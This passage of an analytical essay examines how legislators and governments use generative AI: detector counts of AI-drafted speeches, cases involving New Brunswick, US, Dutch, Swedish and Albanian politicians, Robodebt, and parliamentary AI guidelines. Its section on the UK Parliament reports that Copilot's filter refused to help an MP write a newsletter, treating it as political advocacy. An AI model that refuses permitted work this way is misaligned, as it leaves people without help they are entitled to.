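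The Swedish trend is steadier and is based on more texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026) puts the number of motions written with AI help in the latest session at around 300 out of about 3,000, with no significant difference between parties. That count excludes short motions, which made up more than half of all motions submitted by members. It is hard to guess whether members use AI more or less for those.

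Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model" and read every match. None of the texts disclosed that AI had helped write them, although official guidance recommends disclosing this.

### One word in ten

The Economist analysed speeches in September 2026 with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It estimated that AI had drafted one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. Among the English-speaking legislatures it compared, Australian and Canadian MPs used AI most, and Pangram flagged their speeches at three times the British rate. Members of the US House were not far behind. The US Senate and New Zealand's House used AI least, and the House of Lords used it more than the Commons.

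Members vary widely around the average of one word in ten. More than half of British MPs barely use AI for speeches, while one backbencher had three-quarters of his contributions over the past year flagged. Many of the heavy users first entered Parliament in 2024. Ministers and party leaders, who have better speechwriters and more critics, rarely gave speeches that seemed AI-written. This is compatible with the figures on written statements, since a department could use AI for a routine announcement and leave the minister's speech to a speechwriter.

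Pangram's makers put its false-alarm rate at one in 24,000, and The Economist reports that it flags very few speeches from before ChatGPT. A long run of flagged speeches is therefore hard to attribute to error. Even so, Parliament's heaviest users most often responded with surprise and denial. One MP with a quarter of his speeches flagged said he didn't use AI at work, though he and his assistant joked that the assistant's writing sounded like AI. Both could be telling the truth about themselves as far as they know, but an MP whose staff write his speeches may not know how they wrote them.

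In the Netherlands, the journalists of Investico and De Groene Amsterdammer also used Pangram. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Tweede Kamerleden gebruiken massaal AI. Vooral BBB kan er wat van*, 68 members of the lower house gave nearly 300 speeches in 2026 that AI had largely written. Almost two-thirds of debates included at least one such speech. Members from across the political spectrum gave them, but the detector found none in three parties. The Economist also mentions an analysis in Norway that found AI text in a third of proposed laws.

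### What a detector can't find

These figures don't show who formed the position in a text. A member who writes down her reasons for supporting the assisted dying bill and has a model turn them into a speech will probably set off a detector. A member who has given the bill no thought and asks for a speech in favour probably will too. But if a member asks a chatbot how to vote, follows its answer and writes the speech herself, the detector will find nothing, even though she has delegated her vote.

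The classifier in the study of motions and statements learned to recognise AI wording, whatever the origin of the ideas. Every AI text in its training data began as a summary of something a politician's office had written before chatbots existed, so people had supplied the position and the model had supplied the wording. A text that the classifier does not flag is no better evidence of independent thought, since a lobbyist or a speechwriter may have done the thinking.

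The figures do show how widely a few models are used, which matters if small patterns in how they present a question can sway a whole chamber in the same direction.

### Chatbot remarks left in the text

In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature in Canada, read out a chatbot's note as part of a speech criticising a bill about an advocate for utility customers. The note, meant for whoever had asked for the text, offered "a more natural, flowing version of that section". According to Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, nobody in the chamber reacted, and it was people on the internet who noticed.

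The note suggests that somebody had asked the chatbot to rework a list of points, but it's unclear whose points they were. Oliver may have had his own good reasons to oppose the bill, but the slip shows that he hadn't read the speech carefully beforehand, so he can't have considered and chosen everything he said. Beschizza's account includes no explanation from Oliver. The columnist Justin Ling thought the criticism of the bill was facile, but added that people would dislike chatbots doing politicians' thinking even if the results were better.

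Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had a similar embarrassment a month earlier. A summary of her amendment to the annual US defence bill appeared on a House committee's website with a time of day and the words "Claude responded" in the middle. The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* quotes her as saying that her staff had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar, not to write the amendment, and that she had told them to be more thorough.

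If so, this was administrative help, and the headline was unfair to her. But in another post she called the text an AI summary, which is more than a spelling check. Colleagues with hundreds of amendments to consider may read only the summary, so what it leaves out could affect their votes. Luna also wrote that AI never drafts legislation, because the House's drafting office isn't allowed to use it. But members can still send the office bills drafted by a model, and The Next Web has reported that the office is swamped with them.

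Neither slip seems to have changed a law or misled anyone about a fact. Invented evidence is worse than a stray chatbot remark because it is harder to spot. A reader has to look up a plausible reference to discover that it doesn't exist. Beschizza mentions that South Africa withdrew its draft national policy on AI because the draft cited fake research.

### Letters and speeches by British MPs

Mike Reader, a Labour MP, made the news in 2025 after a train passenger sent newspapers photos of his screen, which showed him using ChatGPT to refine a reply to a constituent. Reader refused to apologise in *I use AI as an MP*, published in The House. He gets more than 500 emails a week, and his office has given its AI tool his policies, priorities and "red lines" so that its drafts reflect his principles. A person always checks, edits and personalises the reply. He also pointed out that some MPs'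 staff draft every email and send it as if the MP had written it.

Reader supplied his views before the model wrote anything, which is a good defence against the complaint that AI is forming them. The defence is weaker when a letter raises something his instructions don't cover. If a constituent asks whether six months is too short for a patient with motor neurone disease, the model has to extend Reader's general view to a new case, and someone in his office then has to notice that the draft contains a position he never took.

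Other MPs objected on different grounds. Charlotte Nichols, also Labour, told PoliticsHome that she wouldn't use AI for casework because she worried about where sensitive information would go. Reader says his office uses a closed system and that he gives it no personal data. Nichols also said that having staff check everything the AI wrote sounded like more work. The Conservative Ben Obese-Jecty compared using AI for casework to using an overseas call centre. That comparison is fair if nobody in the office deals with the problem, but if Reader's caseworker reads the letter about the hospice bed and rings the hospital, the woman has got the most important part of what she asked for, whoever worded the reply.

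In September 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat told the Commons that all he could hear from the Labour side was "ChatGPT generated press releases". The Independent reports that he mocked members for beginning speeches with "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism that ChatGPT often uses. Reader and his staff listen for the same phrase in a game they call ChatGPT bingo.

The phrase is weak evidence that any one MP used AI. PoliticsHome counted it 601 times across both Houses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 in the same period of 2023. AI probably caused much of the increase. But The Economist found almost no AI in speeches as late as 2024, so people must have come up with nearly all of the 227 uses in 2023 without it.

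Tugendhat's comparison with press releases is more serious than his point about style. A press release doesn't reply to anyone, whereas Burke wanted members to decide after hearing one another. But whips were handing out prepared lines to loyal backbenchers long before ChatGPT, so AI has made an old habit easier. A member could also use a model during the debate to check a claim an opponent has just made, and so give a more responsive speech than she could have alone.

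Sarah Hall, a Labour MP and one of the heaviest users in The Economist's analysis, called AI an assistant, not a substitute. She said that every half hour she saves on a speech is another half hour for constituents. She loses little if she has already made up her mind and only needs to put her reasons on the record, but if she would have worked out her view by writing, she saves time on the part of the job that her voters most need her to do. Voters don't seem to share her priorities, since polling for The Economist found that they dislike AI in speeches even more than in condolence notes.

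### The Dutch prime minister's posts

In September 2026 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that it had attributed to AI at least 232 of 1,812 social media posts published since 2021 by the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and his party, D66. Of these, 68 came from Jetten's accounts and 164 from the party's, according to ABC Color's *Primer ministro neerlandés admite usar IA para escribir publicaciones en redes sociales* (2026). From June 2025, when the previous government fell, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. Some of the AI-written posts commemorated the victims of flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and others concerned the state's apology to the Moluccan community for how it treated them after the Second World War.

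D66 said it used AI to prepare first drafts, correct spelling and shorten texts, and that Jetten supplied the material for his own texts, then edited and approved them. It also conceded that politicians sometimes approve generated texts unchanged, according to Kommersant's *De Volkskrant*. Jetten denied that using AI harmed his credibility. He said three-quarters of Dutch people use AI as a tool, and in Hart van Nederland's *Jetten gelooft niet dat AI-gebruik zijn geloofwaardigheid schaadt* he said he would "absolutely" continue using it.

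His critics mostly didn't claim that the posts were wrong. Claes de Vreese, a professor who studies AI, said that these tools produce a desirable emotion, not necessarily the one the politician feels. In *It's the thought that counts*, the journalist Gordon Darroch (2026) rejected the comparison with ordinary users. He wrote that a prime minister's message is supposed to express his leadership, so even asking what share of AI posts would be acceptable misses the problem.

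Tessa van Beest, who has written speeches for several Dutch ministers, made a similar objection in EenVandaag's *Rob Jetten gebruikt AI op social media*. She said people vote for Jetten as a person, and if he says he feels something, they want him to feel it and mean it. A speechwriter's words can meet this standard if they start from what the minister felt, and so can a model's. D66 says Jetten's texts start from his contributions. But a reader can't tell whether a particular post, such as the one about the former Nazi transit camp at Westerbork, began with something he felt or with a request for suitable text.

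The apology is the hardest case to defend. People value an apology partly because they believe the person making it has thought about what happened to them. A prime minister who edits and approves a model's draft may have done so, but the finished text gives the recipients little reason to think so. There would be no problem if the only question were who decided, since nothing in these reports suggests that AI had any part in the decision to apologise.

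The dispute then moved from who wrote the posts to whether Jetten had told parliament the truth. On 16 September, opposition member Van Houwelingen (2026) submitted a list of written questions, *Het gebruik van Artificial Intelligence (AI) door de premier*, asking whether the posts broke government guidance and requesting some of the prompts. Requesting the prompts was better than asking how many posts AI had written, because a prompt can show what Jetten contributed before the model started writing.

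Jetten replied on 29 September that his official accounts, unlike his private ones, had used no AI, and reasoned that he therefore owed parliament no explanation. On 8 October de Volkskrant reported that his claim about the official accounts was untrue, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten informeerde Tweede Kamer onjuist over AI-gebruik* (2026). Pangram had flagged five posts on those accounts, each about 200 words long. Joop's *Volkskrant betrapt Jetten op liegen over zijn AI-verslaving* reports that the government's information service did not deny that AI had played a part and said only that nobody had copied AI output wholesale. The service also pointed to looser guidance, dated a week after the first story. Jetten was still answering questions about the affair on 26 October, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen* (2026).

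A politician can survive the discovery that AI wrote his posts, especially if he admits it cheerfully, but a wrong answer to parliament is more serious, whoever drafted it. Written questions are one of the main ways members hold ministers to account, and AI may be affecting them too. GeenStijl's *Kamerleden stellen AI-vragen aan bewindspersonen om AI-antwoorden terug te krijgen*, a post on a polemical blog, quotes a later Volkskrant investigation into an AI-written question about Chinese charging points at government buildings. Most of the junior minister's answer was also chatbot text. The exchange could still have served its purpose if the member wanted to know the answer and someone at the ministry checked the facts. If neither happened, the record contains an unchecked assurance in reply to a question the member had no interest in.

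### A second opinion in Sweden

Among these cases, only Ulf Kristersson openly said that he consulted AI about the substance of his decisions. In August 2025, as Sweden's prime minister, he told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat to ask what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman later said that no sensitive information went into the chatbots and that Kristersson used them for rough estimates, according to HotNews' *Nu am votat pentru ChatGPT*.

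Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that AI can't give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and only reflects the views of the people who built it. She warned that relying on it for simple things leads to overconfidence, which she called a slippery slope. She also said that voters had not chosen it, a remark that made headlines such as PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*.

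The objection about meaningful opinions matters less than it seems, because a prime minister who asks what the opposite policy would look like only needs arguments he can test, whether or not the model believes them. If the model leans one way, its arguments may be one-sided, but so may a party colleague's. The slippery slope is a prediction about Kristersson's habits that nobody outside his office can check. Experiments on AI advice give some reason to take it seriously, since people often fail to notice how much a chatbot has influenced them.

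Voters had not chosen Kristersson's human advisers either, so the last objection can't rule out asking a chatbot for a second opinion. It would be decisive if he had let the chatbot make the decision. His account, if accurate, describes a fairly good kind of assistance, because someone who asks for the opposite view usually has a view already. But the public has only his word for how he used the answers.

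### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, seemed to go much further in September 2025, when he presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents on the government's website. Rama promised Diella would make public tenders free of corruption.

Diella was hardly a minister in law, though opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. Albania's constitution allows only people who could sit in parliament to become ministers. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he had to answer for its work much as he would for any other government software. The title could still do harm if it led a company that lost a tender to think there was no human official to question.

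In October 2025 Rama announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party, to follow debates and suggest replies. Two months later, the director of the state agency that had developed Diella was under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Even with software that nobody can bribe, people still write the conditions of a tender, choose what the software sees and decide whether to follow its advice.

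### A calculation that became a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was older and far simpler than any of these systems, and it did much more damage. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had declared for that fortnight.

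Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. The software credited him with A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing, so he appeared to have hidden income. If he couldn't find old payslips to disprove this, he could get a bill.

Officials had previously treated a mismatch like this as a reason to investigate. Robodebt removed most of these checks, so a calculation that had helped officials decide became the decision. No minister chose to demand money from this man, and in cases like his, often no official had examined whether the person owed any. In 2019 the government conceded in court that an average alone could not prove a debt. It later refunded or cancelled the debts of more than 400,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme and the people who had kept it going.

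### Which uses drew criticism

Critics of Robodebt and South Africa's policy paper objected mainly to errors. Critics of Jetten, Reader and the MPs who read out AI speeches complained mostly about authorship, and few claimed that the texts were wrong. Critics of Kristersson and Rama objected that AI had no authority to govern. Oliver's case involved both carelessness and authorship, and people would probably have forgiven a misplaced page from a human speechwriter sooner. Luna's critics accused her of letting AI write a law, but the evidence against her was a badly checked summary.

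The ridicule an officeholder received is a poor guide to how much they delegated. Luna may have used AI for little more than proofreading. Kristersson's use came closest to his actual decisions, and the public knows about it only because he mentioned it in an interview. Robodebt left nothing to laugh at in anyone's speeches, and it ran for years, sending demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people.

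News reports over-represent embarrassing cases. A newspaper wouldn't report that an MP corrected a mistake in a model's draft. Journalists also look harder at prime ministers than at councillors. British MPs alone have given a great many AI-written speeches, and only a handful of scandals have followed, so the reported cases can't show how often such use goes wrong.

They may also miss the most serious kind of delegation. If a member privately lets a chatbot decide her vote, others can find evidence of it only if she keeps the conversation and somebody has the right to see it.

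## The rules that legislatures and offices have written

Courts can seldom ask how a legislator made up her mind, so limits on her use of AI must come mostly from her chamber or her own office. Most of the rules they have written require people to check AI output and keep private information out of AI tools. Some also reserve decisions for people, but these rarely define what a person must do for a decision to count as theirs.

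### A template for congressional offices

*Generative AI Use Policy*, a template that US congressional offices can adapt for their staff, bars AI from replacing human judgment on policy positions, votes, how to resolve constituents' cases, hiring and other personnel decisions, and the final editing of anything the public will see. Staff may use approved tools to research a subject, summarise public documents, outline talking points and draft newsletters, but they must then check the facts and edit the text to sound like their office.

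The template does not define "human judgment" or specify whose judgment counts. An aide might ask a model how the member should vote on assisted dying, find its answer convincing and pass it on as his own advice. The member might then vote accordingly because she trusts him. Both could claim to have used their judgment, the aide in agreeing with the model and the member in agreeing with the aide. The office followed the rule if that kind of agreement is enough, but broke it if someone had to weigh the question independently. An office that adopts the template would do well to decide which reading it intends.

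The rule on public content has a different weakness. It requires a person to make the final edit but lets AI write the first draft. The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that much of their influence comes early, while people are still deciding what to say. An aide who improves every sentence of an AI-drafted newsletter may never ask why it leads with the hospice funding and leaves out the doctors' objections.

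### Rules that protect information

The template's longest list of bans is about information. Staff may not give AI tools a constituent's address or health details, the office's internal strategy, or draft legislation that is not yet public.

These bans reserve more work for humans than the ban on replacing judgment does. If the member has already decided to change six months to twelve, a model that drafts the amendment doesn't replace her judgment. But the amendment is unpublished legislation, so her aide may not show it to the model. The letter about the hospice bed describes a man's illness, so a model may not sort it either, even if sorting it would decide nothing.

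That protection will probably shrink as the tools become more secure. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is building an AI platform for sensitive work that runs on its own systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* cover only outside tools available to anyone online, and the Commission assesses its internal tools separately. Luna Mustfa, the adviser to the British AI minister, wrote in The House that models running on a laptop or on British infrastructure could be used to sort the hundreds of emails her office gets each day. Once a tool is secure enough to hold the hospice letter, the office has no reason under a rule about information to have a person read it.

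The US Senate's guidance, which the sergeant at arms sent to staff in the spring of 2026, also seems to be mostly about security. According to NPR, staff get three chat tools, from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but the sergeant at arms hasn't authorised any agents. So a senator can't connect an agent to her inbox, but NPR mentions no rule against asking ChatGPT how to vote. A spokesperson for the Senate committee that oversees the sergeant at arms said offices should have access to AI "subject to individual members and committee policies", which largely leaves each senator to decide whether to use it that way.

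A staffer told NPR that House rules specify the uses for which AI is allowed, with tools from four companies approved in various scenarios. Specifying uses could protect human judgment better than just listing approved tools, because the same chatbot can summarise a hearing or recommend a vote, but the level of protection depends on which uses the rules allow.

Some critics think the Senate is too cautious. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, told NPR that leaks are a significant risk but not the best reason for refusing to approve a tool. He thinks the sergeant at arms has an incentive to say no to avoid blame if something goes wrong. Senator Bernie Moreno called some of the rules crazy. He also said his office uses an AI "staffer" named Albert for research. The office did not reply when NPR asked how Albert runs and whether it complies with the rules.

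The UK Parliament takes a softer approach. Its *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members*, which covers both Houses and members' staff, is advice for people who wish to use AI safely. A committee of each House considered it before publication. Parliament has also experimented with the kind of agent that the Senate forbids for security reasons. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) describes one built for an MP's inbox. It was meant to sort emails into three groups: casework, policy and campaigns, and other messages. It would then forward the casework to a caseworker and draft template replies to the policy and campaign emails. Staff never put it into live use because it was too expensive and complex, and they are now rebuilding it with a cheaper tool. Neither legislature seems to have decided whether a person should do the sorting.

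Davies, a senior official in the House of Commons, also reports that Microsoft's Copilot blocked an MP who was trying to write a newsletter. Its filter refuses requests it classes as possible political advocacy or election influence. Neither House chose this restriction, though people who want MPs to write their own newsletters may like it. The filter is stricter than Parliament's own guidance, which is only advisory. Parliament's digital staff are working with Microsoft to look into the problem.

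### Letters from constituents

Offices differ most visibly over using AI to write letters. Mustfa's office does not use AI for personal correspondence because people who write to their MP expect a reply from their MP. That reason would still apply if the office had a perfectly secure model. The congressional template lets AI draft standard responses that contain no personal information, and Mike Reader's office has AI draft individual replies.

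Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), drafted an AI policy for his party colleagues. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) reports that the draft restricts the use of AI to decide voting positions or write speeches, as well as its use in letters to constituents, opinion articles, parliamentary questions and quotes for press releases. Andrews calls speaking in parliament, deciding on legislation and communicating with constituents "essential elements of democracy".

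Yet the same draft lets AI "assist" with correspondence, parliamentary questions and amendments. The two lists are compatible if assisting means something like suggesting a missing point in a letter a person has written. But a busy aide could describe almost any use as assistance, so the policy needs examples of what goes too far.

Andrews would also let AI generate policy options and counterarguments. If a member picks from five options generated by a model, and none of them involves extending the time limit for patients with neurodegenerative diseases, she may never consider extending it. The rule against letting AI decide her voting position would not prevent this, because she decided it herself.

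AI helped draft this policy. A policy paper isn't on the restricted list, and Andrews put his name to this one and can answer questions about it.

Legislatures have mostly left letters from citizens to members' own offices. COSAC, a forum of parliamentary committees on EU affairs, asked the EU's parliaments and chambers about their AI tools in early 2026 for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of the thirty that described what the tools were for, eighteen used them to draft or summarise documents, and none used them to manage correspondence from citizens. These answers cover the chambers' own systems, not the software that members' caseworkers use.

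### "Written, checked and willing to defend"

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times, MEPs accepted that AI could support evidence-based policymaking and help simplify and evaluate EU laws, but said it should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. They also proposed an "observatory", a small unit within the Parliament that would study how AI affects democratic processes.

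TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes that the resolution is not binding. Even if it were, the word "purely" would leave a large gap, as "solely" does in data protection law. A member who follows a chatbot's advice without thinking still casts the vote herself, so the decision is not purely automated. Members of the parliament of the Swiss canton of Geneva disagreed about its October 2026 instruction on texts generated solely by AI. A rule with that wording would not clearly cover a text in which a member had rewritten one sentence.

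Eight days before the resolution, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, spoke at an event on the use of AI in its work. She said that drafting an amendment with AI can't replace a constructive discussion with a colleague. Her point is partly that members might skip the negotiation. A model can write a compromise between two parties' positions in seconds, but somebody still has to find out whether the parties would agree to it.

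According to the Italian news agency AGI, Chiocchetti said that people must have written and checked every text the Parliament votes on, and must be willing to defend it. Anyone who reads a new regulation should be able to find out who decided and hold them to account.

Checking is the easiest of these conditions to apply. It would catch amendments that cite nonexistent laws, which are now more common in the Parliament, but not an amendment that cites only real laws and specifies twelve months because the model's draft did.

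The condition that people must have written the text is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it would rule out any amendment drafted by a model, however carefully the member had thought about it. Chiocchetti can hardly have meant that, since his advice to members assumes that they use AI. He advises them to be open about it, keep sensitive material out of public tools and check everything before sending it out, because it has their name on it. He worries about the risk of delegating political debate to a chatbot. Requiring that people have chosen what the text does would address that worry more directly.

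Being willing to defend a text comes closest to public defence, and a sensible member will want to understand a clause before she promises to defend it. But it is easy to be willing before anyone asks a hard question. The minister who closed the maternity unit was willing to defend her decision, using reasons she got from a model after she had made it. Chiocchetti's test would be stronger if the member had to be able to defend the text when she tabled it.

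He said in early November that the administration would present new guidelines on AI to the Parliament's leadership very soon. In Italy, a committee of the Chamber of Deputies began to examine 33 pages of AI guidelines for deputies on 30 July 2026, with adoption scheduled for September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*. Under the guidelines, deputies should verify anything that AI generates or summarises, and whoever orders its use remains responsible for the content. The amount of human oversight should also depend on the nature and effects of the text. This standard is vague, but it allows a deputy to treat a list of meeting dates differently from a clause about who may receive help to die.

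### Guidelines that parliaments borrow

Parliaments that want to write their own rules can start from international models. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that works with parliaments abroad, published 40 recommendations in its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024). The guidelines explain why each recommendation matters, whether any parliament is known to follow it, and how to put it into practice.

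In *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to use AI to support the human parts of representation and decision-making but not to replace them. It also advises them to keep human oversight of lawmaking that uses AI, have experts validate the output, and be extremely cautious for now about putting AI into their core legislative systems. The IPU suggests starting in a "lab environment" with jobs such as summarising texts or producing records of debates.

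One of the IPU's reasons, that parliamentary work needs judgment and ethical consideration that current AI systems can't replicate, repeats the "machines cannot do it" argument. Its other reason, that people are essential to democratic representation, will stay valid longer.

These documents have some influence. Spain's parliament told COSAC that the IPU's work had inspired its internal guidelines, which were awaiting final approval in February 2026. Borrowing saves time, and seven of the 33 chambers that answered COSAC's question about obstacles said they lacked a formal AI policy or had found it hard to adopt one. But it is easy to copy a phrase such as "human oversight" without deciding what the overseer has to do.

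### Staff have duties that members don't

Elected members are subject to fewer of these rules than the people who work for them.

| Document | What it keeps from AI | What it allows | To whom it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template for US congressional offices | Replacing judgment on positions, votes, cases, personnel and final edits; private information | Research, summaries, first drafts | Staff of offices that adopt it |
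| US Senate guidance (2026) | Independent access to email, chats and files | Three chat tools | Senators and their staff |
| European Parliament staff rules (2024) | Sensitive information, in public tools | AI-assisted work with a label | Staff |
| European Parliament resolution (2026) | Political responsibility; purely automated political decisions | Help with evidence and with simplifying and evaluating laws | Not binding on anyone |
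| Italian Chamber's guidelines (submitted July 2026) | Replacing human judgment; confidential information, in public tools | Help that a person verifies | Deputies |
| Andrews's draft (2026) | Voting positions, speeches, letters, questions | Summaries, policy options, "assisting" with drafts | Nobody yet; he proposed it to colleagues |

Since April 2024, European Parliament staff have had to mark anything they produce with AI's help as "AI-assisted", according to tportal's *AI halucinacije i izmišljeni zakoni brinu Bruxelles*. Members don't have to disclose how they wrote an amendment, a question or a speech. In July 2026, the Parliament's committee chairs asked Chiocchetti for guidelines for members, after several people at one of their meetings warned that members and assistants were increasingly using AI for legislative documents.

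The European Commission is stricter with its officials, who may not use a chatbot to write answers to MEPs' questions, although MEPs may use one to write the questions without disclosing it. In the spring of 2025, Metsola suspected that the Commission was using AI to answer MEPs' written questions. Index's *Újabb botrány rázza meg az Európai Bizottságot* (2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson replied that officials may not use generative AI to create external documents. The Commission was, however, testing AI to pass questions to the right department and to find relevant earlier material.

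If the argument from representation is right, this is the wrong way round, because people voted for the MEP's convictions and not the official's. The usual explanation is that an institution employs its staff and can give them instructions, whereas a member answers to voters. The administration of the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, followed the same pattern in November 2025 when it adopted rules that bind its employees and give examples of permissible and impermissible uses. Training follows the pattern too. Of the 36 chambers that answered COSAC, 18 had trained only staff to use AI or understand its implications, while seven had trained both staff and members.

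The congressional template includes a form for each staff member to sign, with no line for the member of Congress. Staff must report suspected misuse, but the template lists no penalties and names nobody to report to. An aide who suspected that the member was letting a chatbot choose her votes would presumably have to raise it with the member.

The few rules that reliably bind members are technical. The European Parliament disabled the built-in AI functions on members' official devices because its IT department couldn't guarantee the security of the data, according to Spotmedia's *European Parliament blocks AI functions on official devices used by MEPs*. Members had to comply on those devices. But switching off a function only controls what software can reach, and a member can still ask a chatbot on her own phone what to think.

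The European Parliament might have to change its rules of procedure to bind members in any other way, and its constitutional affairs committee handles such changes. Rule 11 already provides for a code of conduct on integrity and transparency, which needs a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720. The 405 members who voted for the November resolution would be enough, though they may be less willing to support a duty they have to carry out every week than a principle that binds nobody.

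Under Rule 11, the code may not otherwise restrict members in exercising their office. A duty to disclose AI use would probably fit within a code on transparency. A ban on members letting a chatbot choose their vote looks much more like a restriction on how they do their job, so it would be harder to adopt even if it could be enforced.

### Telling people that AI was used

Metsola wants people to know when lawmakers have used AI so that voters can hold them to account. Existing rules differ on when lawmakers and their staff must disclose it. European Parliament staff must label all AI-assisted content. Under the Italian guidelines, deputies would disclose AI's role only if it had a significant effect on material meant for people outside the Chamber. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure for some published texts on matters of public interest, but exempts those that have had human review or editorial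 oversight. It would therefore seldom apply to a newsletter that an aide had edited. The congressional template doesn't require disclosure to constituents.

Readers learn little from a label such as "AI-assisted", because it would appear both on a speech whose grammar a model had corrected and on one whose whole argument came from the model. A member who asked a chatbot how to vote and then wrote the speech herself could reasonably think she had nothing to label. If most documents carry the same label, people will stop reading it.

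Disclosing what the AI contributed would be more informative. The member could publish a sentence with her amendment saying that she decided on twelve months after talking to two neurologists and that a model drafted the clause. A colleague could then ask her about the neurologists. She might lie, and a detector couldn't prove it. But she would have made a specific statement to her chamber, which could get her into trouble if it turned out to be false. Rob Jetten's trouble over his posts grew when a newspaper reported that what he had told parliament about them was untrue.

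Disclosure may also reduce trust in whoever discloses. When it is voluntary, only the honest members run that risk, while the others appear to have done all the work themselves. Requiring every member to disclose would spread the risk more fairly. That is a better argument for compulsory disclosure than the hope that it will stop members from relying on AI, because in the writing experiments, warning people that their assistant was biased did not reduce its influence on them.

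### Leaving members free

Andrews would restrict his own use of AI in speeches and letters but does not want to impose this on everyone. tportal reports that he considers these core tasks that voters elected members to do, but told Politico that other members' use of AI is "their choice" and that he fully understands it given their workload.

There is a good case for his restraint. A chamber that could punish a member for relying too much on AI would first have to find out how she reached her position. It would need her prompts, which may contain a constituent's medical history or her plans for defeating the government. The majority would probably control the investigation and would have an interest in starting with the opposition. Courts are a bad place to enforce such a limit because of much the same danger.

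Restrictions would also disadvantage some members more than others. A member of a large party can get a briefing from the party's researchers, while an independent with two aides may have no summary unless a model writes one. The IPU recommends fair access to AI across a parliament. A ban on drafting with AI would mainly favour members who already have staff to draft for them.

No one yet knows which practices work best. The European Parliament's staff rules date from 2024, when few offices had to think about AI agents that could act on an inbox by themselves. If a chamber lets one office write its letters without AI and another edit a model's drafts, rather than making every office work the same way, each can learn from the other's mistakes.

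The European Parliament has so far, in effect, left its members free in how they use AI. Its leadership decided that AI's role should include "empowering Members in fulfilling their mandates". When Nielsen (2024), in *AI generative software*, asked for documents explaining what this meant for drafting laws and amendments, the Parliament referred him to its general guidelines on responsible use and a note on governance. It added that it had no roadmap of the kind mentioned in the minutes of the leadership's meeting.

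The case for leaving members free to use AI as they choose is strongest when it affects only their own thinking, and weaker when it creates work for other people. The Parliament's lawyers spent two days disproving one chatbot's legal advice. An amendment that cites a nonexistent law still has to be translated, and colleagues still have to read it. A chamber doesn't have to ask whether members used AI in order to require them to explain their amendments in committee and confirm that the laws they cite exist. Having to check a citation does not limit a member's independence.

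Freedom also depends on voters being able to find out and judge how members use it. Each member could publish her own policy, as Andrews has begun to do for his party. She might promise to write down her view on every free vote before she consults a model, and to answer letters about a dying relative herself. No official could check whether she had kept the first promise, but her opponent could ask her about it at the next election, and she would have to explain how she had decided on twelve months.

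## Drawing the line task by task

A member who wants to publish her own AI policy has to decide what a model may do in each part of her office's work. Two frameworks can help her, although they were written for government departments rather than legislators' offices.

### Two frameworks for public bodies

Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy. The first is a clear and fair line of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The people held accountable need discretion as well as consequences for their choices. A junior official who would lose her job over a system's mistakes, but has no power to change what it does, is in what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", because she takes the blame for the system much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

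The second condition is that people can verify the system's output, even if they don't understand how the model works. If the system lists the points on which two documents disagree, for example, someone can check the list by reading both documents.

The third condition is that AI must not weaken either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, which are to carry out the law faithfully and to keep the state able to serve the public in the long run. A department that automates its benefit claims might apply the law faster and more evenly, but have too few experienced staff left to cope if its AI supplier goes bankrupt. Schmitz and Bryson think public bodies seldom have to trade one purpose against the other, because most are inefficient enough to improve at one without getting worse at the other.

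They want to prevent what they call "ethics sinks", which are responsibility gaps that people fail to notice because they treat the AI system as if it were responsible. For example, a health minister creates one by telling a committee that "the system" closed the maternity unit.

The second condition soon stops being useful to a legislator's office, because nobody can verify, for example, that twelve months is the correct limit for patients with neurodegenerative diseases. Schmitz and Bryson write that AI should not decide between contested policies, but an office first has to notice which of its tasks involve such a choice.

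Caputo sorts the decisions of American agencies into three types. Type 1 decisions apply fairly definite rules to many individual cases, such as whether an applicant's illness meets the legal definition of disability. Type 2 decisions set technical rules based on a large body of evidence. One example is a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles, which changed only one number but took three years and drew 700,000 comments. In Type 3 decisions, reasonable people disagree about values even when they agree on the science, for instance about how to weigh a drug's safety against patients' access to it.

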